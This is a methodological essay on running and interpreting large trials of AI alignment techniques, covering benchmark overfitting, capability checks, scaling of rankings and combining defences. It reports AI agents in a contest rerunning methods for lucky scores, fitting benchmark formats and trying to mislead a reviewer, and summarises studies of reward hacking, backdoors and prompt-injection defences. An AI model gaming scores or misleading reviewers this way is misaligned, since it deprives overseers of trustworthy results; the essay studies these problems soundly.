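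Searches that optimised a single benchmark give clearer evidence of fitting. One team of agents worked only on Open Prompt Injection, and its winner closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark. On the two other prompt injection benchmarks that the main contest scored, the figures were −11.9% and 2.0%. Three larger searches on jailbreaks had the same outcome, with almost no average improvement on the tests each team had not optimised. Such methods fit a benchmark's style or format, so testing them on new items from the same benchmark would not expose the problem.

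### Lucky reruns

A second monitor read the agents' work after each search and flagged 39 of the 1,601 entries as cheating. In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent had imitated a benchmark's format in its training data, and in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer (some entries involved more than one of these). Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a rerun of a method that already worked well.

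Rerunning a method can raise its score through luck alone, because the leaderboard keeps the highest result and ignores worse ones. An agent can get the same benefit without breaking any rule by changing a minor setting each time, and a monitor can hardly tell this from honest tuning. Organisers could instead show the average of all runs of a method. Reruns would then make the score more accurate, and entrants would have no reason to hide them.

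### What the capability check let through

The trial rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities. After each training run, the scoring program tested the model on 300 knowledge questions from MMLU, 200 maths problems from GSM8K and 200 prompts from IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions. A method failed only if the 95% confidence interval for its score on at least one of these tests lay entirely below the untreated model's interval.

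Checking whether the intervals overlap is a weak test, because they can overlap even when the difference between the scores is significant. With 200 prompts and scores near 70%, the intervals separate only after a drop of about 13 points, whereas an ordinary significance test would detect a drop of 9. A paired test on the same prompts would usually detect even smaller drops. Chen and colleagues put the check's detection limit at roughly 11 to 13 points and acknowledge that it rules out a collapse but doesn't show that capability is unchanged.

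IFEval scores fell for all ten winning methods, and five of them lost between 9.5 and 12 points. Most of those five drops would probably have been significant in an ordinary test. Any one drop might still be noise, but noise is a hard way to explain all ten. The true losses may also be larger than the measured ones, because a method was more likely to pass if chance made its measured drop smaller. Chen and colleagues wrote in an early PDF that the methods preserved general capability, and in the current version they write that the methods "largely" do.

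A check should require evidence that little has been lost, as in an equivalence test. For example, the organisers could accept a method only if they can rule out a drop of three points or more. If the two models give different results on a fifth of the questions, the test needs about 1,400 questions to give a harmless method an 80% chance of passing. Testing every entry this thoroughly would be slow, but the organisers could do it for the finalists.

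The threshold can also decide which method wins. In a week-long search on a 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring method got 48 points but was rejected for refusing too many harmless requests, and the best accepted method got 22. In a similar search on a 72-billion-parameter model, the winner passed the refusal check by 0.001 on a ten-point scale and might well fail if the team repeated the check.

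### How much contests overfit in practice

Kaggle, a platform for machine learning contests, divides each test set into a public part, used for the leaderboard during the contest, and a private part, which decides the final ranking. The difference between the two scores shows how much entries have overfitted to the public part. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared these scores in 120 contests and found little overfitting, even in one with 35,000 submissions. Among the best entries, the effect was usually below one percentage point. The contests with large gaps mostly had very small test sets or a non-random split.

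Roelofs and colleagues doubt that limiting the reuse of test sets makes results more reliable. But Kaggle already limits how often people can submit and awards prizes on the private scores, so entrants have little reason to overfit the public ones. Those rules may partly explain the low rates of overfitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) warns that entrants can easily overfit the public leaderboard, but it plots the contests with the largest gaps between public and private scores. Its warning is compatible with the findings of Roelofs and colleagues, which describe the typical contest.

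AI agents can submit far more often than people, but they don't necessarily overfit more. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had Claude agents develop models for eight tasks, such as classifying images, in up to several hundred attempts each. The scores the agents saw stayed close to the models' scores on separate data.

Their explanation is that good methods have short descriptions. A few familiar choices, such as the type of network and the batch size, can't contain much information about particular test items. To test this, they had a fresh agent rebuild each model from a description of at most 32 tokens. The rebuilt model matched the original or came within 5% of it in 38 of 41 cases. When they gave the agents full access to the test data and told them to maximise the score by any means, 38 of 102 models scored over 10% better on that data than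 on separate data. Fresh agents with a 128-token description could not reproduce any of those 38 results.

*AIRA_2* (2026) is less reassuring. It reports that AI agents in machine learning contests would win medals 9 to 13 percentage points more often if they chose their final entry by its test score instead of their own validation score. This gap probably overstates how much the agents overfit to their validation scores, because choosing by test score also favors entries that got lucky on the test.

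None of this shows that alignment contests are safe from overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 test items as protection, and Bertran and colleagues' agents worked with 5,000 or more, but the benchmarks in the alignment contest had about 200.

### Rules that make overfitting harder

The simplest rule is to limit the number of submissions, which gives entrants fewer chances to score well by luck and less information about the test. Organisers often also round the published scores to hide tiny differences. Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions*, object that such limits also make it harder for entrants to improve their work.

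Blum and Hardt's Ladder allows unlimited submissions but reveals less about each one. It works as follows:

1. The organisers score the new entry on the hidden items.
2. If it beats the entrant's previous best score by more than a set margin, they publish the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
3. Otherwise they show the previous best score again.

From most submissions, therefore, an entrant learns only that they were not clearly better, and can't collect many small lucky gains. For a test with *n* items and *k* submissions, the Ladder's largest error grows at most in proportion to the cube root of log(*k*)/*n*. On an ordinary leaderboard, the majority-vote trick can produce an error proportional to the square root of *k*/*n*. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions raises the limit on the Ladder's error by about a quarter and the majority-vote error tenfold, as long as the test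 is large enough.

Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets the margin automatically, at one standard error of the difference between the new entry and the previous best. If the two entries get different results on a fifth of 200 items, the margin is 3.2 points. In an alignment trial, the margin should also include the variation between training runs, or lucky reruns would pass too easily.

The rule seems to do honest entrants little harm. When Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest, the top of the ranking hardly changed. Bertran and colleagues restricted feedback further, telling their agents only whether each model had improved on the best so far. These agents did as well as agents that saw full scores, or slightly better.

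The Ladder cannot make up for a small test, however. With 5,000 items, 50 submissions and seven improvements, Bertran and colleagues' version guarantees that the last published score is within 4.7 points of the true score. With 200 items, the margin grows to 23.5 points, which is too wide to be useful. Chaibub Neto and colleagues also found a way to defeat the Ladder on small tests, by repeatedly adding whichever variable had caused the latest jump in the score. In simulated data with nothing to predict, ten rounds of this cut the error on the leaderboard to about 0.4, although the error on new data would have stayed near 1. They propose publishing an average over random resamples of the test items, which blurs the score slightly.

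Entrants can also get around the Ladder by using several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The agents in the alignment contest shared all their results, so a limit for each agent would have achieved little. Organisers should treat agents that share results as one entrant.

Organisers can also replace the test items. By 2024, the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest in abstract reasoning, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). If they had drawn new tasks for each round, entrants would no longer have gained by fitting their systems to the old ones. Feedback other than scores can leak information too. In the first experiment of *Autoresearch with Coding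 Agents* (2026), the error reports showed the agents which answers the test expected, so the researchers couldn't tell better algorithms from memorised answers. For the second experiment, they removed this information and kept 107 test cases that only they could score.

An alignment contest should end with a test on a different benchmark, because a method fitted to the old benchmark's format could still score well on new items from it. The organisers could retrain the top five methods from their frozen descriptions, with ten new seeds each, and publish every score on the new benchmark. At half an hour per run, this would take 25 processor-hours for each failure, about a third of what 150 attempts use.

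## Whether rankings hold in larger models

Most of the trials described so far used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters because they are cheap to train. Companies deploy much larger models. A developer may take a small-model ranking as support for three different claims: a technique will still help in a larger model, its gain will be as large, and the techniques will rank in the same order.

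Techniques can still help in a larger model even if the size of their gains or their order changes. Suppose technique A adds 20 points to a small model's honesty score and technique B adds 10. If they add 10 and 5 points to a large model's score, the gains have halved but A is still better. If they add 4 and 6, the developer should choose B instead. The order matters most to someone choosing between techniques of similar cost, but researchers have tested it least.

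Kendall's rank correlation, written τ, measures how well two rankings agree. It looks at every possible pair of techniques and counts how many pairs are in the same order in both rankings:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs.

Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one reverses the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. If 80% of the pairs of techniques are in the same order in both rankings and the rest are reversed, τ is 0.6.

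### The reversal between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters

Li compared training algorithms on four sizes of Qwen 2.5, measuring the percentage of GSM8K maths problems that each model solved. KTO learns from single answers labelled good or bad.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
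| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |

At 0.5B, SFT, IPO, KTO and DPO were within 0.7 points of one another, so their order at that size means little. The four methods that Li ran at both 1.5B and 3B kept the same order, and the large change in ranking came at 7B.

Five methods have scores at both 1.5B and 7B, giving ten pairs to compare. SFT fell from first to last, reversing four pairs. SimPO rose from last to first, reversing three more, and DPO overtook IPO and KTO, reversing another two. Only IPO and KTO kept their order, so Kendall's τ is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8. If the order at 7B were random, a correlation this low would occur about 4% of the time.

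Li concludes that model size caused the reversal and advises developers to test techniques on models of the size they will deploy. The advice is sound, but the evidence that size was the cause is weak.

### Other explanations for the reversal

The 7B runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, while the runs in the table for smaller models updated all the weights. To separate the effect of model size from that of training method, Li also trained the 3B model with LoRA. The results were close to those of full training. SFT scored 18.0% with LoRA and 18.4% with full training, DPO scored 16.0% and 14.4%, and SimPO scored 6.9% with both. Full training at 7B did not fit on the hardware, so Li's conclusion assumes that LoRA also makes little difference at that size.

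The 3B model is poorly suited to checking this. It scored only 10.7% before training because Li used strict matching, which counts an answer only if it is in the expected format. Flexible matching, which looks for the number anywhere in the answer, gave the same untrained model 62.9%, falling to 44.3% after SFT, 42.9% after DPO and 40.6% after SimPO. By that measure all three methods did serious damage, although SFT and DPO seem to help under strict matching. Because the score depends so much on format, the comparison could fail to show substantial differences in how LoRA and full training affect the model's maths.

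The learning rate may also have mattered. Li used the same rate for LoRA and full training, but LoRA usually works best with a much higher one. SFT's gain of only 0.6 points at 7B could mean that the training barely changed the model. This can't be the whole explanation, since DPO gained 8 points with the same setting.

The 7B scores also lack a usable measure of seed noise, because Li fixed the seed fault only for the 1.5B and 3B runs. The repeated 7B runs of SFT, DPO and SimPO show no variation, so each method effectively has only one run. DPO's two runs at 3B differed by four points.

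Format affects the 7B ranking too. The table below compares the two ways of matching answers, using the runs from before the seed repair:

| Method | 1.5B, strict | 1.5B, flexible | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.7 | 55.6 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 52.3 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.7 | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| DPO | 51.2 | 49.8 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 43.4 | 43.1 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

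Under flexible matching, SimPO's lead over SFT at 7B shrinks from 9.4 points to 0.7, and DPO ranks first. Six of the ten pairs reverse instead of nine, so τ is −0.2. A random order would give −0.2 or lower 41% of the time. Flexible matching also makes mistakes. If a model keeps writing after a correct, properly formatted answer, the program may pick up a later number, which is probably why SimPO scored lower. But a ranking that depends this much on how a program reads the answers is not good evidence that SimPO is the best method for larger models.

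SFT's fall from first to last appears under both kinds of matching, so it is worth testing properly, with full training and working seeds. Li's results are reason enough not to assume that a ranking will hold in larger models. But they come from maths problems, so they don't show how often rankings of safety techniques change.

### Safety techniques in larger models

Some safety techniques stop helping when researchers use them on a larger model with a more realistic training process. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes one such case. Midtraining comes between pretraining on large amounts of text and later training for particular skills. Tice and colleagues had reported that training on invented documents about well-behaved AIs made models behave better. OpenAI tried this on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models.

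The experiment compared three models. The first was trained on 230,000 documents in which an AI faces a choice and does the right thing. The second was trained on the same number of documents in which the AI does the wrong thing, and the third skipped this stage. All three then had the same training in maths, coding and reasoning, without any safety training, and ended up about equally capable.

On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the arms ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found. On most tests of chat behaviour, the models trained on good examples scored about the same as those trained on bad examples, and both did at least as well as the model that skipped the stage. When the models acted as agents, such as on coding tasks they could pass only by cheating, the average scores of the three arms did not differ significantly.

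Without the arm that used bad examples, the chat results would have looked like a benefit of reading about good behaviour. OpenAI's team suggests that documents of either kind may simply make alignment more prominent to the model. Each arm had only one run, and the experiment changed the later training as well as the model size, so it can't show that size made the technique less effective.

Chen and colleagues got a more encouraging result in their contest among AI agents. For each of the ten failures, they tested one chosen method on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had used. The methods still scored better than the untreated model on the hidden benchmark. This is evidence that a technique will still help after a modest increase in model size. They didn't test the other leading methods on the larger models, so it isn't known whether the winners would still rank first.

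Gains often change in size as models grow. In *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025) steered models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters toward or away from refusing harmful requests. According to their fitted curve, the largest change in the probability of the chosen answer fell from about 21 percentage points in the smallest model to 9 in the next and 8 in the largest. The curve has three adjustable numbers and was fitted to only three models, so its close fit is not evidence that it holds at other sizes. Steering away from refusal worked better than steering toward it at all three sizes, even though the effects shrank.

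Ali and colleagues chose the best layer for each model but did not tune the steering strength. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025), which did vary the strength, found that a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 was more robust to perturbation than the 8-billion-parameter version. Larger models may therefore need stronger steering, so a trial with one fixed strength could underrate how well steering works in larger models.

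Whether a technique seems to improve with model size can also depend on the measure. Unlearning is training that tries to remove particular knowledge from a model. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), measures of forgetting were roughly the same at all sizes, while larger models kept more of their other abilities. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) found that larger models were better at suppressing direct answers about the target facts but kept more of the related biographical information. In a trial that only asked direct questions, unlearning would seem to work better in larger models, even though they kept more of the knowledge.

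The amount of training a technique needs can grow with model size at different rates for different behaviours. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, measured this on Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using a preregistered plan and one training recipe at every size. The compute needed to correct false answers hardly changed with size. For risky stated dispositions, it grew roughly as the 0.48th power of the number of parameters, so the largest model needed about 11 times as much compute as the smallest. The results for sycophancy were too uncertain to classify. A trial that gave every size the same compute could therefore make a technique appear to stop working in large models when it only needs more compute.

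Canale also planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Training that used the known trigger removed the backdoor within 256 examples, while general safety training failed to remove it at four of the five model sizes.

The most relevant evidence on the order of techniques comes from Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models that take images and text with three reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO, RLOO and DAPO. To encourage reward hacking, they highly rewarded one exact refusal phrase and penalized anything else. They then used a much larger model to judge how often the answers were hacks.

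At 2 billion parameters, DAPO's hacking rate was 67%, about the same as RLOO's. It fell to 49% at 4 billion and 46% at 8 billion, while RLOO stayed at 67% to 68% and GRPO between 48% and 53%. DAPO therefore replaced GRPO as the algorithm with the lowest rate, and RLOO had the highest rate or close to it at every size. The final gap between GRPO and DAPO is only a few points, which a new seed could plausibly reverse. DAPO's fall of more than 20 points is much stronger evidence that an algorithm's effect depends on model size.

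Yao and colleagues also compared two ordinary rewards, one that mainly checked the form of the answer and one that also compared it with a reference answer:

| Parameters | Hacking rate, form only | Hacking rate, reference answer | Difference in points | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 17.1 | 40% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 16.6 | 50% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 6.4 | 35% |

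The second reward was better at each of these sizes. Its advantage in percentage points shrank by more than half, but the share of hacking it prevented stayed fairly similar. Organisers who want to claim that a gain keeps its size need to say in advance whether they mean the difference in percentage points or the share of hacking prevented.

### What pretraining research has found

Researchers have measured whether techniques keep their ranking across model sizes much more thoroughly in pretraining, where mistakes are expensive. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) pretrained models on 25 versions of a training dataset, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. It then tested how well small models predicted which dataset was better for the largest models, using the largest models' average scores over three seeds.

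Rankings from models with 150 million parameters had about 80% of the pairs in the right order, which corresponds to a τ of 0.6, while guessing would get half right. The 25 datasets form 300 pairs, so about 60 were wrong. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting a curve through results from several small sizes and extrapolating it, and none predicted better than a single small size for the same amount of compute. This is surprising, because only extrapolation could predict that one dataset will overtake another. They often saw datasets appear to overtake others, but could not easily tell this from noise.

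How reliable the predictions were depended heavily on the test. Very small models already predicted the order on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, almost no models smaller than the largest were informative. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, explain part of the difference. They divided the spread of scores between models by the random variation within a training run. On tests where this ratio was higher in small models, their order tended to hold more often in large ones, with a correlation of 0.79. Neither the spread nor the random variation alone predicted this well.

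Using a finer measure in small models often helped predict rankings in larger ones. When Magnusson and colleagues scored two coding tests by the probability a model gave to the correct answer, instead of by whether it solved the problem, the share of correctly ordered pairs rose from near chance to about 80%. A small-model trial of honesty techniques could record the probability of the honest answer, but organisers would have to check that this predicts honest behaviour, which the pretraining results don't show.

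Identical settings can make a small-scale ranking less reliable. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 datasets, tuning the larger models' settings separately for each dataset, as a developer would. When all the small models used the same ordinary learning rate, their ranking of the datasets had a Spearman's rank correlation below 0.75 with that of the tuned larger models. This measure compares positions in the two rankings instead of counting pairs.

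A learning rate 10 to 100 times smaller raised the correlation above 0.92. The team's explanation is that results from very small steps mostly reflect how well a dataset matches the test, while larger steps add effects that depend on the exact settings. This method may not work for alignment techniques, because training with such small steps might not change the model's behaviour enough to measure.

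Comparisons of optimizers, the rules that turn training errors into changes to a model's weights, show how settings can create an apparent effect of model size. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested ten alternatives to AdamW, the standard choice. The best were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW in models with 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Muon ranked first with moderate amounts of data, but two other optimizers overtook it when each model had eight times the usual amount.

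Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, got a different result. When they used a formula to adjust the learning rate and another setting as the models grew, Muon and two similar optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When the settings did not follow the formula, the advantage quickly disappeared.

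The two studies also used different amounts of data, so settings may not explain the whole disagreement. But by Qiu and colleagues' figures, a 2% difference in a model's loss corresponds to about 40% more compute, so slightly worse tuning could hide the entire advantage. Wen and colleagues extrapolated the settings for their largest models and checked them with a full search only for AdamW.

Rankings are more likely to hold between models of similar size. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found almost the same order of optimizers at 124 and 210 million parameters, which is less than a doubling. A large deployed model can be a hundred times the size of a 7-billion-parameter trial model.

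### Designing a trial across sizes

Organisers should run at least some of the arms at three or more model sizes. With only two, they can't tell a trend from a peculiarity of one model, such as the formatting trouble Li's 3B model had. Every technique needs suitable settings at each size, either from a separate search or from a tested rule for adjusting them. The training method, the amount of data and the scoring must follow the same plan at every size. If one size requires LoRA, all of them should use it.

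A change in order between two sizes may be chance, so the organisers need to test for an interaction, meaning that the difference between two techniques depends on size. They calculate the difference at each size and subtract one from the other. In Li's repaired runs, SFT beat DPO by 5.3 points at 1.5B and lost by 7.4 at 7B, a change of 12.7 points. If the 7B runs varied as much as DPO's two runs at 3B, the standard error of this change would be about 4.1 points, making the change about three standard errors. With flexible matching, it would be about 2.6 standard errors. SFT and DPO probably did change places, but the test can't separate the effect of size from that of LoRA.

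An interaction, meaning a change in the gap between two techniques from one model size to another, takes more runs to detect than the gap itself, because its estimate combines the noise of four averages instead of two. With a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, detecting a three-point gap at one size with 80% power takes about 7 runs of each technique, or 14 in total. Detecting a three-point change in the gap from one size to another takes about 14 runs of each technique at each size, or 56 in total. A significant interaction also doesn't prove that the order reversed, since one technique's lead may only have shrunk. To show a reversal, the organisers need a significant difference at both sizes, in opposite directions.

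Noise also makes two rankings look less alike than they are. Suppose 20 techniques get five runs each at both model sizes, with scores varying by 2 points between runs of the same technique and true effects varying by 1 point between techniques. Even if the true effects were identical at both sizes, only about 69% of the pairs of techniques would come out in the same order. If the true effects varied by 2 points, about 81% would. Agreement of 70% could therefore come from a perfectly stable order or a rather unstable one, depending on how much the true effects vary.

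The organisers can correct for this if they know what share of the variance in scores is real at each size, which is the same quantity that determines how much to shrink the scores:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(real share at small size × real share at large size).

In the example with effects that vary by 1 point, the real share is 0.56 at both sizes, so an observed correlation of 0.40 becomes 0.71 after correction. The formula applies to the ordinary correlation between scores, and roughly to Spearman's. It is unreliable when the real share is small or the trial has few techniques. A simpler check is to split the runs at one size into two halves, rank the techniques in each half, and compare the rankings. If the two halves agree no better than the two sizes do, with the same number of runs behind each ranking, there is no evidence that size affects the ranking.

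Testing every technique at the target size is usually too expensive, but the organisers can test the best few from a smaller trial. Suppose a small-scale trial of 20 techniques ranks about 80% of pairs correctly, as in *DataDecide*, and the techniques' true effects at the target size have a standard deviation of 2 points. In the large model, the small-scale winner will on average be about 3.0 points better than a typical technique. If the organisers rerun the top five at the target size, with enough seeds to make noise negligible, the best of them will be about 3.6 points better than a typical technique, compared with 3.7 for the best of all 20.

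If the small-scale ranking did not predict performance in the larger model at all, its winner would on average be no better there than a typical technique, but the best of the five would still be 2.3 points better. Two or three arms drawn at random from the rest of the ranking are also worth adding, because they could reveal a technique that does badly in small models and well in large ones, and they would show whether the small-scale order is worth trusting next time.

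The final runs need an untreated model of the same size for comparison. At Li's prices, running five DPO-like finalists ten times each on a 7B model would cost about $900.

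## Using a ranking outside the trial

A developer who reads a trial's results usually has a different model and different users from those in the trial, and already has other safety techniques in place. The developer may also worry about failures that the trial did not measure. Critics of megastudies are partly right to argue that these differences leave developers with little to learn from a ranking.

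### When the setting changes

Megastudies are most needed when results depend heavily on the setting, which is also when their rankings are least likely to hold elsewhere. Collins calls this a Catch-22. He would not apply the gym results much beyond similar gyms, and he suspects that testing a few interventions in several settings would inspire more confidence than one large trial. He usually advises businesses and governments to run their own experiment.

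The problem is large for nudges, which are small changes in how an organisation presents a choice. *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions* (Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) compares nudges to a sleeping pill that adds eight minutes of sleep a night on average, but could add 108 minutes or take away 92. That range covers many different nudges, so it overstates how much the setting matters for any one of them. A better guide is a study that tested the same nudge, a preselected option, on 11 groups of participants. The nudge had a significant effect in ten groups, but the size of the effect ranged from about 0.2 to 0.9 standard deviations.

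Some alignment techniques depend on the setting more than others. *SafeTune* (2026) compares ways to protect a model's safety training when developers fine-tune it for a new task. Three methods that repair the model afterwards did almost equally well across model families, while several methods meant to make it more resistant to damage barely beat no protection. *Alignment Backfire* (2026), which covers 16 languages, found that safety interventions can have the opposite effect in some of them. It recommends testing a model in every language people will use with it.

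A trial that includes several models and tasks can measure how much the setting matters. Suppose the effects of 20 techniques vary for two reasons. Some techniques are better everywhere, which contributes a standard deviation of 2 points, and some happen to suit a particular setting, which contributes another 2 points. Leaving out measurement noise, this is how much better than a typical technique the developer's choice would be in the developer's own setting:

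| How the developer chooses | Average lead in points |
|---|---|
| Takes the winner of a trial in one other setting | 2.6 |
| Takes the winner of a trial in four other settings | 3.3 |
| Tests five random techniques in its own setting | 3.3 |
| Tests the top five from the one-setting trial in its own setting | 4.7 |
| Tests the top five from the four-setting trial in its own setting | 4.9 |
| Tests all 20 techniques in its own setting | 5.3 |

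Collins's advice holds up well, since testing five random techniques in one's own setting works as well as using the winner from four other settings. But using the shared trial to choose which five to test raises the lead from 3.3 to 4.7 points. That advantage would shrink if results depended more on the setting.

### Why the winner won

A contest shows which entry did best, but not why. Collins compares megastudies to Google's test of 41 shades of blue for its advertising links, which earned the company an extra $200 million a year but had little scientific value. Not knowing why an entry won is also a practical problem, because a developer adapting a technique to another model needs to know which parts of it matter. In the gym study, some programmes sent two text messages and others sent nine, so a programme might have done better because of the number of messages rather than the idea behind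 them.

Attribute analysis looks for features that successful arms share. Duckworth and Milkman advise researchers to register the features in advance and to state how they will code them. They can count some features, such as the number of words. For others, such as how surprising a message is, they need ratings from people who resemble the participants. The analyst then fits an equation such as

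effect(*a*) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × repeated(*a*) + *b*₂ × ownership(*a*) + remainder(*a*).

Here "repeated" is 1 if arm *a* included more than one message, and "ownership" is 1 if the wording suggested that the vaccine already belonged to the patient. Both are 0 otherwise. The coefficient *b*₁ estimates how much repetition adds among messages with the same kind of wording.

In the Walmart trial, the winning arm first told patients that they could get a flu shot at Walmart and, 72 hours later, that one was waiting for them. This arm combined a repeated message with wording that implied ownership, so we can't tell from its success alone which one helped. In an analysis of message attributes across all 22 arms, repeated messages did significantly better than single ones, and ownership wording generally did better than other wording. According to slides about the trial published by Fondation Mérieux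 (2023), informal, interactive messages were less effective.

Pooling arms makes such comparisons more precise. With about 30,000 patients per arm, the difference between two single arms has a standard error of about 0.38 percentage points. For two groups of 11 arms, it falls to 0.11. But this counts only chance variation between patients, and arms that share a feature also differ in other ways. If those other differences have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, they contribute a standard error of about 0.21 points. Adding patients can't reduce that error because it depends on the number of messages, and the trial tested only 22 on its nearly 700,000 people.

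The scientists also chose the features of their own messages, so a team that sent two messages may also have written better ones. An attribute analysis therefore produces ideas to test in the next experiment. Duckworth and Milkman suggest that future megastudies vary features systematically, for example by sending the same message at several lengths or frequencies.

Organisers of an alignment trial could code features like these:

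| Feature | Possible values |
|---|---|
| What the technique changes | Prompt, activations or weights |
| What the model learns from | Example answers, preference pairs, rewards or nothing |
| Who produced the training data | People, the model itself or another model |
| What the data covers | The specific failure or good conduct in general |
| How it protects other abilities | Ordinary data mixed in, a limit on changes to the model, or nothing |
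| How much it uses | Number of examples and processor-hours |

Chen and colleagues coded the 1,601 methods from their contest among AI agents in a similar way. A model rated each method's complexity from 1 to 100, and more complex methods tended to score higher. But the agents' methods became both more complex and more successful as the search went on. Among methods from the same stage of a search, the relationship was weaker or reversed. Developers relying on a simple attribute analysis would have wrongly concluded that they should make their methods more complex.

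### Combining techniques

Developers usually use several techniques together, and the two best techniques in a ranking may not be the best pair. A factorial design tests techniques both separately and together. For two techniques this takes four arms, known as a 2 × 2 design: neither, the first, the second, and both. The table below gives invented honesty scores for two such designs, one combining technique A with B and the other combining A with C:

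| | Without A | With A |
|---|---|---|
| Without B or C | 50% | 62% |
| With B | 60% | 63% |
| With C | 55% | 68% |

A and B are the best single techniques, but A and C are the best pair. This could happen if A and B both teach the model to admit what it doesn't know, while C stops it from flattering users. The interaction measures how far a pair differs from the sum of its parts:

interaction = both − first alone − second alone + neither.

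For A and B it is 63 − 62 − 60 + 50 = −9 points, and for A and C it is 68 − 62 − 55 + 50 = +1 point.

A factorial design uses training runs efficiently because every run provides information about both techniques. With 40 runs and a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, the standard error of A's average effect is 0.63 points. It would be 0.77 if the organisers split the runs equally among an untreated arm, A and B. But the average can be misleading when the techniques interact. In the example, A adds 12 points without B and 3 points with it, so the average of 7.5 describes neither case. The interaction has a standard error of 1.26 points, so measuring it as precisely as the average effect takes four times as many runs.

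Twenty techniques make 190 pairs, which is too many to test properly. Organisers can instead test combinations of the five finalists, which make only ten pairs. They should also include pairs of techniques that work differently from each other, because a technique like C might not reach the final on its own.

In *Defenses at Odds* (May 2026), Meng, Chen and colleagues tested what happens when developers apply one technique after another. They used six techniques, two each for safety, privacy and fairness, on six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They applied every ordered pair of techniques with different goals to each model, for 144 combinations. In 57 of them, the second technique improved results on its own goal but worsened results on the first technique's goal.

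The results depended on the model. Applying NPO, an unlearning method, after DPO cut the rate of harmful answers from 27% to 14% on the 7-billion-parameter Gemma, but raised it from 47% to 51% on a 1-billion-parameter Llama. The order of the methods also mattered, as *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) had found for knowledge editing, unlearning and compression.

The count of 57 probably includes a good deal of noise, because Meng and colleagues trained each combination only once and counted any increase in the first risk, however small. In 19 of the 57 cases, the second technique undid less than 5% of the first one's gain. The most consistent conflict is hard to explain by chance. It involved CAT, which trains a model to resist adversarial changes to its input. Applied after either of the two fairness techniques, CAT undid between 19% and 72% of the fairness gain in each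 of the 12 cases.

Techniques can also conflict when they have the same goal. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DefenseComposer*, a different team from the one behind the contest, tested 13 defences against prompt injection, alone and in combinations of up to four. These defences work while an AI agent runs, for example by removing suspicious text or limiting which tools it can use. Some of the results were:

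| Defences | Normal tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 13.3% |
| Marking the boundaries of content and restricting tools | 77.5% | 0.4% |
| Rewriting untrusted text and extracting the relevant parts | 50% | 11.3% |
| Marking untrusted content, two kinds of cleaning, and checking actions | 5% | 0% |

The four-part defence stopped every attack in this test largely because it kept the agent from working. The agent failed 38 of 40 normal tasks, and the team attributed 30 of those failures to interactions between the defences. For example, one defence could remove evidence that a later one needed to approve an action. When the team designed attacks for each combination, the four defences and the better pair both let 8% through, so the extra layers gave no more protection against these attacks.

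Well-chosen combinations can still help. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo, 2026) compared 15 defences against 19 attacks and found that no single defence was best everywhere, but some combinations gave substantial safety with little loss of usefulness. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) combined two ways of keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model's answers. It reports that filtering the pretraining data left the model vulnerable to prompts containing a few examples of the information, and that adding circuit-breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, made it robust to them.

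### Failures that a trial cannot measure

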